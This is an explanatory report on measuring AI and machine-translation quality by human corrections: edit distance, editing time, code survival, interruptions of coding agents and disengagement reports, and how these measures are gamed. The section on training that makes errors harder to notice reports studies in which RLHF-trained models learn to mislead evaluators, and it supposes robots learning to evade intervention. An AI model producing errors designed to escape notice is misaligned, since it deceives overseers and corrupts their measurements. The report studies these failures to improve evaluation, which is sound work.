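Other changes could lower Time to Edit without any reduction in the machine's errors. Editors may get faster with practice or check less because they trust the machine more, and their software may improve. Translated considers the effects of its editing tool and of translator quality negligible. As evidence on quality, it reports that errors per thousand words in the finished translations did not change significantly. This is a useful check for skimming, which would normally leave more errors, but it doesn't rule out faster editors. In fact, Translated's *Localization Efficiency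 Metrics* credits T-Rank, the company's system for assigning translators, with lowering Time to Edit. A drop from better assignment would reflect the translators rather than the machine's drafts.

### How much generated code people keep

The simplest measure in software is the acceptance rate, the share of a model's suggestions that programmers accept, or the share of an agent's pull requests that maintainers merge. Programmers sometimes accept code and soon abandon it, as in the study by Liang and colleagues. Acceptance can also be automatic. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can let it act without asking for approval each time, and an approval rate for those sessions would reflect that setting rather than the users' judgment of the output. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users do this in about 20% of sessions and very experienced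 users in over 40%.

Code survival is the share of generated code that remains at a later point, such as when a developer commits it or months after a project merges it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured survival up to the commit, using almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. Developers deleted about 30%, and the agents overwrote about 8%, typically after the user complained.

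That leaves less than 3% that developers overwrote by hand. Unlike post-editors, who correct the text themselves, these developers mostly threw code away or told the agent to redo it, so counting only their own edits would miss most of the correcting.

In vibe-coded sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agent's code reached a commit, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote the code together. But an automatic scanner found about 3.2 times as many new security problems per committed line in the vibe-coded sessions. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher survival rate may reflect either better code or less scrutiny. The security figures make less scrutiny a serious possibility, though the two kinds of session may also have involved different tasks.

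The two styles rank in the opposite order when compared by time. Vibe coding took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines, and collaborative coding took 5.5. Most of this is the agent's running time, so it doesn't measure human correction effort.

### Changes after merging

Researchers can follow code for months after a project merges it. Churn is the amount of recently added code changed or deleted within a set period, so high churn means low survival. Studies disagree about how agents' code compares with human code on churn and survival. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) summarise several in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. One found that human code survived longer than code from all five agents it examined. Another found that agents' code was replaced at a similar rate to human code but had more bug fixes. In a third, Claude Code had less churn than human developers,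 while Codex and Devin had about the same. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which followed 37,623 pull requests for 90 days, reports that agents differ more from one another than from people on several measures.

Rahman and colleagues tested how far such results depend on the method. They analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects in 88 ways. Their main statistic is the hazard ratio, which is the rate at which agents' still-unmodified lines are modified at any given moment, divided by the same rate for human lines. A ratio below 1 means that the agents' code lasts longer. An earlier study of the same projects, *Will It Survive?* (2026), reported a ratio of 0.83.

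Its results show how much the counting rules matter:

| Lines counted | Agents' lines modified | Human lines modified | Hazard ratio within projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copied or generated files, each pull request weighted equally | 28.0% | 34.5% | 0.83 |
| No copied or generated files, each line weighted equally | 23.4% | 30.1% | 0.91 |
| All files, each line weighted equally | 23.3% | 50.3% | 0.92 |

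Only the first ratio differs significantly from 1. The human figure rises to 50.3% because about a third of the human lines are in files copied from elsewhere or generated by tools, and updating such a file replaces all its lines at once. The hazard ratio hardly changes because it compares code only with other code in the same project.

For agents working under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost every analysis gave a ratio below 1. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did once the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

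A line can be modified without being faulty. In the earlier study, only 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' code were corrections, compared with 32.5% for human code. The researchers had inferred the purpose of each change from words in its description, which is error-prone. When they searched for parts of words, the term "auth", which was meant to find work on authentication, also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits. This inflated the share of agents' code that people seemed to have changed as a precaution.

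A reviewer may send code back for changes one or more times before it is merged, and the number of review rounds measures this rework. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' results on commits suggest that the count can be a useful warning. But with coding agents, much of the rework happens in conversation before anyone opens a pull request, so a count of formal review rounds misses it. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, where a turn is a user's message and the agent's response to it.

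### How often users interrupt coding agents

Interrupting an agent while it works is the closest equivalent in software to taking over from a robot. Anthropic found that people with around ten sessions of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%, even though they were more likely to let it work without approval.

Anthropic attributes the higher rate to a change in how people supervise. Beginners tend to check each action before it happens, so they have less reason to stop the agent partway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the higher rate doesn't mean that the agent makes more mistakes for experienced users. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also attempt harder tasks. The data cover only accounts opened after September 2025, so anyone with hundreds of sessions is a very heavy user and may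 never have behaved like a typical beginner.

An interruption isn't always a correction. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stopped the agent in 32% of cases to add missing technical context or correct it, and in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, they stopped it because they already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups, so the percentages are approximate.

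Many corrections also happen without an interruption. Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 4.5% of turns, while users objected in their next message about ten times as often.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions alone would be weaker evidence of improvement, since people might also intervene less because they had stopped paying attention. But Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and Claude judged which sessions succeeded.

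### Other causes of a rise or fall

Two reasonable rules for removing breaks from editing logs can also remove work, most likely on the errors that took the most thought. Terribile's data leave out any stretch of more than two minutes without activity in the editing software. A linguist who spends five minutes checking a chemical name in a reference book appears to have spent no time on it, while a 90-second chat with a colleague counts as editing. Translated discards sentences that took more than ten seconds per word, or 90 seconds for a nine-word sentence. An editor who compared "Do buy this product" with the original, suspected a missing "not" and looked for confirmation could easily exceed the per-word limit.

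The mix of tasks also changes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. If a repair session needed six interventions and any other session needed two, this shift would lower the average from 3.3 to 2.8, or by about 17%, even with no improvement in the agent. Comparing repair sessions only with other repair sessions would avoid this problem, unless the repairs had become easier or harder.

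Skill affects whether a correction happens. In sessions that ran into trouble, people whom Anthropic's classifier rated as novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. An abandoned session may have a short correction time and no corrected version, however bad the agent's work was. To reduce the effect of differences between people, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compares developers with themselves at different levels of AI use, measured from the tools' logs. This removes the effect of lasting differences, but not of what each person learns over time.

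People's standards can rise as machines improve. A customer who once accepted any understandable translation may start asking for a particular style, and the distance between draft and corrected version will then grow even if the drafts are getting better. Software standards change too, which may be one reason METR's maintainers rejected some human patches that their projects had once merged. Review also changes. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that pull requests took longer to close after teams introduced automated reviewers. That delay comes from the review process and needn't mean that the code got worse.

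Some errors are found only after the first correction is finished. According to Translated, machine translations have about 50 errors per thousand words, a first professional reduces this to about 10, and a second to 5. The second professional therefore catches about half of the errors that the first one missed, and the record of the first correction doesn't include them.

Code can take much longer to fail. In the data Rahman and colleagues re-analysed, people had modified between 8% and 12% of the lines within two weeks of merging, depending on who or what had written them. By the end of 2025, at least five months after each pull request, the figures were 28.0% for agents' code and 34.5% for human code. A study that stopped after two weeks would have missed most of these changes. Even in the longer study, a line with an undiscovered security hole counts as surviving.

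## What happens when a measure becomes a target

A correction record can mislead even if nobody is trying to improve the figures, but once pay, funding or a model's training depends on the figures, somebody has a reason to try. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. The corrector, the system and the organisation that reports the figures can all exploit a correction-based measure.

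### Paying correctors by edits or by the hour

As machine drafts improved, translation agencies needed a new way to pay the people who corrected them. In *wanted fair and simple compensation* (2011), the software company MemSource proposed basing pay on the edit distance between the draft and the corrected version. Some translation buyers instead ran productivity tests and applied a flat discount. Slator, which covers the translation industry, presents edit distance as a way to standardise pay, and Terribile notes that some agencies use it this way.

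Suppose an agency pays ten pence per word edit. A post-editor earns ten pence for restoring the missing "not" and £1.20 for the twelve edits in the battery sentence, even though the battery sentence is less dangerous. Checking a correct sentence against the original earns nothing, but changing "big" to "large" in it earns ten pence. *Guidelines for Dealing with Compensation Models*, from GALA, an association of translation companies, calls this a conflict of interest, because post-editors are supposed to leave alone anything good enough. GALA gives no figures for how often post-editors make needless edits.

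Distance-based pay also gives editors a reason to skip checks. *Edit distance* (Schelfhout, 2022) gives the example of a sentence about equipment for growing cells, whose technical terms the editor has to look up one by one. If the machine got them all right, the distance is zero and so is the pay. An editor can therefore earn more per hour by checking less and adding harmless changes. The distance then overstates the error where the editor made needless changes and understates it where unchecked mistakes remain.

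Paying by time includes pay for checking but rewards slowness. Terribile's data had a two-minute cut-off for inactivity, so a linguist on hourly pay could have had idle time counted by pressing a key every minute. GALA also asks whether editing time should include pauses and research, and how much tracking intrudes on the editor. It suggests these difficulties may explain why few companies use time tracking. A fixed price per word removes the reward for needless edits and slowness, but it rewards skimming, which lowers both edit distance and editing time.

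In a poll on a GALA call, 90% of the members taking part thought post-editors usually disliked how they were paid. This is second-hand evidence of discontent, and it doesn't show that anyone manipulated a measure.

Needless edits could also affect the translation engine. The agency that Terribile studied used an engine that learned from its linguists' corrections. With such an engine, any needless edits an agency paid for would become training data.

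### How GALE controlled its editors

The US defence research agency DARPA tied research funding to measured results in GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation), a programme that paid three teams to build systems that translated Arabic and Chinese. Roukos (2006) gives the targets as 75% accuracy in the first year and 95% in the fifth, where accuracy is 100 minus HTER. According to Tom's Hardware's *DARPA funds automatic language translation project*, the worst team each year could be cut.

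Language Log's *HTER* (2008) reports that by 2008 the targets for news articles were 80% for Arabic and 75% for Chinese. A team had to reach the target on 90% of the material, so a good average wasn't enough. Errors in the worst tenth didn't affect the result, however serious they were.

The teams didn't choose their editors, who were recruited by the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the evaluation, and had first run a pilot to test how much the editor matters. *Edit Distance* (Przybocki, Sanders and Le, 2006) describes the pilot, in which five people corrected three systems' translations of ten Arabic news articles.

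| System | Lowest HTER from any editor | Highest HTER from any editor |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Middle | 38.3 | 45.3 |
| Worst | 41.4 | 50.7 |

All five editors' scores put the systems in the same order. But the editor who made the fewest changes had a better score for the worst system than any of the other four had for the middle one. If each system had been given a different editor, the ranking could have depended on which editor each system got.

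Glenn, Strassel and colleagues (2008), in *Management of Large Annotation Projects Involving Multiple Human Judges*, explain how the consortium dealt with this in GALE's second phase, when 36 editors corrected 390,000 words:

1. Applicants corrected ten test sentences, attended a training session and corrected the same sentences again. The consortium kept those who made only necessary changes.
2. NIST divided the translations into kits of about 1,200 words, using a design that spread teams, languages, genres and document lengths evenly.
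3. Two editors corrected each translation independently, making as few changes as they could. The editing tool showed them the HTER of each sentence.
4. A second editor checked each of the two versions, restored lost meaning and removed unnecessary edits.
5. Software flagged kits with a high score or with unedited passages, and managers spot-checked others every day.

The consortium's website listed the expected payment for each kit, which suggests that editors were paid by the kit. If so, they gained nothing from making extra edits or working slowly. They could still gain by rushing, which the second editor and the flags were meant to catch.

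Editors can also become stricter or more lenient over the years. The remedy Roukos lists is to have editors correct a fixed set of old translations again, so the second phase included 12,000 words from the first. If editors once made 30 edits per hundred words on this material and now make 33, they have become about 10% stricter, and a new system's score needs adjusting before it can be compared with an old one.

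Editors told to change as little as possible can leave errors in, as in Snover's experiment. In the reference for Language Log's example, police arrested three employees of a haulage firm on suspicion of dumping chemical waste. In the corrected output, "three officers of a freight industry" were arrested "for dumping" it. The score is 10 edits for 34 words, or 29.4. A stricter editor would have changed "officers" to "employees" and might have restored the point that they were only suspected, which would have made the system's score worse.

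BOLT, a later DARPA programme, also used two editors and a second check. According to NIST's *BOLT Activity A Machine Translation Evaluation Plan for Phase 2* (2013), the official score for each sentence was the lower of the two HTERs. This rule filters out needless edits, but it also favours an editor who missed an error. Of Sarti's 24 translators, 10 restored the missing negation. If two such editors worked independently, both would restore it about 17% of the time. On average, the lower score would therefore include about 17% of the edits needed to fix the error, while the mean of the two scores would include 42%. BOLT's second check should have raised both figures, though by how much depends on the checkers.

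### Training a system on its users' edits

A machine can't ask for more pay, but developers can train it to lower a score. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, propose a framework called PRELUDE, in which a writing assistant tries to minimise the total edit distance between its drafts and the user's corrected versions. Their method works as follows:

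1. The user gives the assistant a task, such as summarising an article.
2. The assistant finds the most similar earlier tasks and the preferences it inferred from them, such as "bullet points, brief". A language model combines these into one description.
3. The assistant writes a draft with this description in its instructions.
4. The user edits the draft. The cost is the Levenshtein distance in tokens.
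5. If the cost is below a threshold, the assistant stores the description it used. If the cost is higher, a language model compares the two versions, infers a preference that would explain the edits, and stores that.

The method changes only the stored descriptions, not the language model. GPT-4 simulated the user, with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document. Over 200 summarising tasks and 200 email-writing tasks, the method had a lower total edit distance than the alternatives the researchers tried.

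If the user overlooks an error, the measured amount of correction is zero. In step 5, the assistant then treats the description that led to the faulty draft as confirmed, and will use it again for similar tasks.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, go further and retrain the model itself. They distinguish three ways to learn from a draft *y* that the user edited into *y′*:

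- Imitation: make the model more likely to produce *y′*.
- Preference: make *y′* more likely relative to *y*.
- Cost: predict the edit distance for possible drafts and favour those with a low prediction.

When a user leaves an error unedited, imitation teaches the model to produce the faulty text, and the cost method gives that text a perfect score. In the preference formula, the terms for *y* and *y′* are equal and cancel, so the model learns nothing from the example. Preference learning therefore has a small advantage when users miss errors, though Misra and colleagues did not plant errors to test this.

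They did test users who correct only part of what is wrong. A language model simulated either a full corrector, who enforced every preference, or a partial corrector, who enforced a random selection each time. After training on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails, each system wrote for the full corrector. The table shows the edit distance divided by the length of the draft.

| Training | Summaries, full corrector in training | Summaries, partial corrector | Emails, full corrector | Emails, partial corrector |
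|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and preference together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training the model to imitate partly corrected summaries barely helped, because it learned to write partly corrected summaries. Preference training on the full corrector's edits made summaries worse than no training. Models trained on preferences also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off any output once it began to repeat, and the scores in the table are for the trimmed text.

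Combining imitation and preference reduced the edit distance for summaries from 0.95 to 0.21. But edit distance is the only quality measure in these results, and no person read the summaries, so we can't tell how much of the reduction comes from better summaries and how much from text that this corrector tends to leave alone.

The last method in the table keeps learning while people use it. It tries each trained model and increasingly uses the one with the lowest average edit distance. Suppose every draft from one model contains an obvious error that takes five edits to fix, and every draft from another contains a plausible error that would also take five edits, but that users miss 60% of the time. Their average edit distances are 5 and 2, so the method ends up favoring the second model, even if its errors are more dangerous.

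### Training that makes errors harder to notice

A reward that depends on what people notice can favor a model whose errors escape notice, even if no one intends to deceive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training of this kind favors errors that people miss.

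Researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes each per question, and for the programs, 10 evaluators had ten minutes each per program. The researchers knew the correct answers in advance and paid evaluators more for being right.

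After training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, that share rose by 18.3 points.

The evaluators approved or rejected answers but didn't correct them, so the effect on a correction-based measure has to be inferred. Suppose people correct every wrong answer they reject, and each correction takes the same number of edits. If they accept 41.0% of wrong answers, they correct 59 of every 100, and if they accept 65.1%, they correct 35. The total distance falls by about 40%, although all 100 answers were wrong in both cases.

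Correction time would fall too, but perhaps by less, because people still have to read what they accept. Some of the trained programs were also harder to read, which could lengthen correction time without changing the distance. This makes time a slightly better warning than distance, though the time limits in Wen's experiment would have hidden much of this effect.

The models were far weaker than current ones, and a person with more time might do better. Automatic translation metrics provide later evidence of the same general problem. Developers sometimes tune translation systems to score well on a particular metric. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) measured how well metrics agreed with human judges in 14 language pairs, with and without the systems that might have been tuned this way. When they left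 those systems out, agreement improved for the metrics that developers most often tune for. It changed little for simple word-matching metrics, which developers now rarely use for tuning. Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training.

Robots trained to need fewer interventions could develop a similar fault. Wang and colleagues found that people step in when a robot moves unexpectedly, so a robot rewarded for a low intervention rate might learn to move in ways that look normal until it is too late to intervene. None of the robot studies described earlier tested for this. The path distance would not reveal the fault either, because without an intervention there is no corrected path to compare with.

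### When the corrector is a machine

Researchers increasingly use language models as correctors, which removes the effects of pay and tiredness. But a model's correction time depends on its size, the hardware and how much it reasons before answering. That time is a poor measure of how hard the error would be for a person to correct, and a faster computer could halve it. Distance depends on the model and its instructions, but not on the hardware.

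Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4, when asked to edit a draft, always made changes, even if the draft already met the user's preferences. Even a perfect assistant would therefore have had a positive edit distance, so they had GPT-4 first decide whether the draft needed editing. The distance also depends on which model simulates the user. When Misra and colleagues replaced one simulated user with another, keeping the preferences and the assistant the same, the untrained assistant's average distance fell from about 0.95 to 0.85 for summaries and from 0.51 to 0.42 for emails.

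A correction contest at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation shows how hard it is to make automatic correctors change only what is necessary. WMT (2025) asked for systems that improve a machine translation "with as few changes as possible". Entrants received the source text, the translation, a quality score and a list of marked errors. The main score was the gain in COMET, an automatic metric trained to predict human quality ratings. A second score set this against the amount of editing:

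gain-to-edit ratio = (COMET after correction − COMET before) / TER between the two versions.

The test had 6,000 passages, translated from English into six languages. Lavie and colleagues report these averages for the six entries:

| Entry | What the corrector did | Quality gain | Gain-to-edit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI-S1 | Retranslated, with a model chosen by the quality score | 0.020 | 0.016 |
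| Phrase-S1 | Improved fluency, reasoning in steps | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Pacifico | Explained the errors, then corrected them | −0.006 | −0.033 |
| Phrase-S3 | Corrected errors only | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Phrase-S2 | Improved fluency | −0.010 | −0.024 |
| SurreyPAI-S2 | Blanked out the marked errors and filled the gaps | −0.011 | −0.007 |

Leaving every translation unchanged gives a gain of zero, and four of the six entries scored below that. Lavie and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is hard even with information about where the errors are. They suggest this is partly because most of the drafts came from large language models and left little to improve. Several entries did best in Icelandic, where the drafts were weaker.

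The winning system's gain for Icelandic was 0.037 and its ratio was 0.027. Dividing the gain by the ratio gives roughly 137 edits per hundred words, which amounts to rewriting the text. Phrase-S3 gained 0.027 with about 43 edits per hundred words, the best ratio in that language but the third-best gain. An organiser who wanted few changes and one who wanted the highest quality would therefore pick different winners.

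The three Phrase entries corrected identical drafts, using the same family of models with different instructions. By the same rough calculation, the edit rate for Icelandic was 43 per hundred words when the model was told to correct only errors, 50 when it was told to improve fluency, and 55 when it also reasoned in steps. Anyone using such a corrector to measure errors could therefore raise the distance by more than a quarter by changing the instructions.

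The ratio is also misleading when corrections make the text worse. A loss of 0.01 gives a ratio of −0.1 if the corrector edited 10% of the text, but −0.02 if it edited 50%. For the same loss, more editing brings the ratio closer to zero, which looks like an improvement. SurreyPAI-S2 lost the most quality in the table but has a better ratio than the other three entries that made translations worse. A team that expects its corrector to do harm can therefore raise the ratio by having it make extra changes.

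COMET, like the ratings it is trained to predict, doesn't directly measure harm to the reader. The ratio rewards a short edit that raises the predicted rating, and that may not be the edit that removes the most dangerous error.

### Figures that organisations choose how to collect

An organisation can improve its figures by choosing which corrections to count, without influencing the corrections themselves. The best-known example outside translation is the disengagement report, which California required each year from companies testing self-driving cars on public roads. Companies had to report how often a car left autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Journalists and companies often turned the reports into a ranking by miles per disengagement.

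The companies' figures in that ranking weren't comparable. Some takeovers, such as those at the end of a test, didn't count, and each company had to decide which ones safety had required. A company that told its drivers to step in early would look worse than one that let its cars carry on. The companies also tested on different roads and in different traffic, and their reports left out tests in other states or on private tracks.

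The choice of roads alone can make a large difference. Suppose two companies have identical cars, which disengage once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 1,000 miles in cities. If one company does 90% of its driving on motorways and the other does only 10% there, they will report about 5,300 and 1,100 miles per disengagement, and the first company's cars will appear nearly five times as good.

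In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect the driving. These would count the car's faults instead of the driver's responses, so a cautious driver would no longer make the car look worse. But someone would still have to recognise each failure and decide whether it qualifies.

A distance is just as sensitive to the choice of test material. *Identifying Common Challenges for Human and Machine Translation* (Friedman and Strassel, 2008) reports that GALE's systems had an average HTER of 23.5 on Chinese news articles and 33.1 on talk shows. A team tested on equal amounts of both would score 28.3. If it could change the mix to 80% news, it would score 25.4, a 10% improvement with the same system. GALE prevented this by choosing the test material itself and setting separate targets.

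### Testing the safeguards

Seeded errors are the most direct check on skimming, because an editor who misses them lowers the distance but also lowers the share of seeded errors found. But that share is an imprecise estimate of how often the editor catches errors unless many are seeded. If an editor fixes 9 of 20 seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about a quarter to two thirds. If the same editor fixed ten of the machine's own serious errors, the machine may have made as few as 15 such errors or as many as 38.

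Editors who learn to recognise the seeded errors can exploit them too, for example by looking only for swapped numbers. The seeded errors therefore have to be as varied as the system's own. Including passages known to be correct would help detect needless editing, since they require no changes. WMT's organisers run a similar check on their human judges by having them all assess one fixed set of translations. Lavie and colleagues report that this tests reliability better than improvised attention checks.

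A second, independent corrector can find errors that the first one missed, and comparing their findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one corrector finds 12 serious errors, another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second corrector found half of the first one's errors, so if the two are independent, the second one's 10 are about half of all the serious errors, which makes the total about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain.

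The estimate is too low if both correctors tend to miss the same plausible errors, as people often do. Correctors may also disagree about what an error is. In Guerberof Arenas's *Quality is in the eyes of the reviewer*, three reviewers checked the work of the same 24 translators, and their results differed significantly.

In WMT's data, the value of a second scorer depends on the type of error. Two people scored each translation from 0 to 100, and Lavie and colleagues tested how well the second person's scores picked out the translations that the first had scored below 10. On a scale where 100% means perfect agreement, the result was 98% for Egyptian Arabic and 86% for Serbian, where systems had often used the wrong dialect or alphabet. It was 24% for Estonian and 13% for Russian. The frequency of such low scores also varies by language and affects these figures. Still, a second scorer seems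 to be most reliable where one is least needed, on failures that are obvious at a glance.

A fixed standard of correction mainly limits needless edits. NIST's *Post Editing Guidelines For BOLT Machine Translation Evaluation* (2014) tell editors to leave "twenty-two dollars and fifty cents" alone if the reference has "$22.50", and to accept synonyms and reordered clauses if the meaning is the same. But editors must delete "evening" if the reference only says that a bomb went off on Tuesday. Preserving the meaning comes before every other rule, including the one about making few edits. An organisation can check for forbidden changes by comparing the text before and after editing, but this won't reveal errors the editor missed.

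Reporting distance and time together exposes some kinds of exploitation, because they affect the two measures differently.

| What happens | Distance | Time | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corrector makes needless edits | Rises | Rises a little | Passages known to be correct |
| The corrector works slowly | Unchanged | Rises | Several correctors on the same drafts |
| The corrector skims | Falls | Falls | Seeded errors |
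| The system's errors become harder to notice | Falls | Falls, but reading time remains | An independent answer or test |
| The organisation picks easier material | Falls | Falls | Test material chosen by someone else |

In the first two cases, the measures diverge or move by different amounts, which gives someone a reason to investigate. Schelfhout recommends using distance this way, treating unusually high or low values as a reason to look closer rather than as an answer. In the other three cases, both measures improve together, as they would if the system had really improved.

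Severity grades separate dangerous errors from clumsy ones, but only among the errors that someone has found. If an editor misses the error in "Do buy this product", there is no correction to grade. The grader therefore needs to work from the original output and the source, not from the list of corrections, and shouldn't be someone whose pay or product depends on the result. NIST planned a check of this kind for BOLT, in which bilingual judges would rate the same sentences that the editors corrected for accuracy of meaning, but not for harm.
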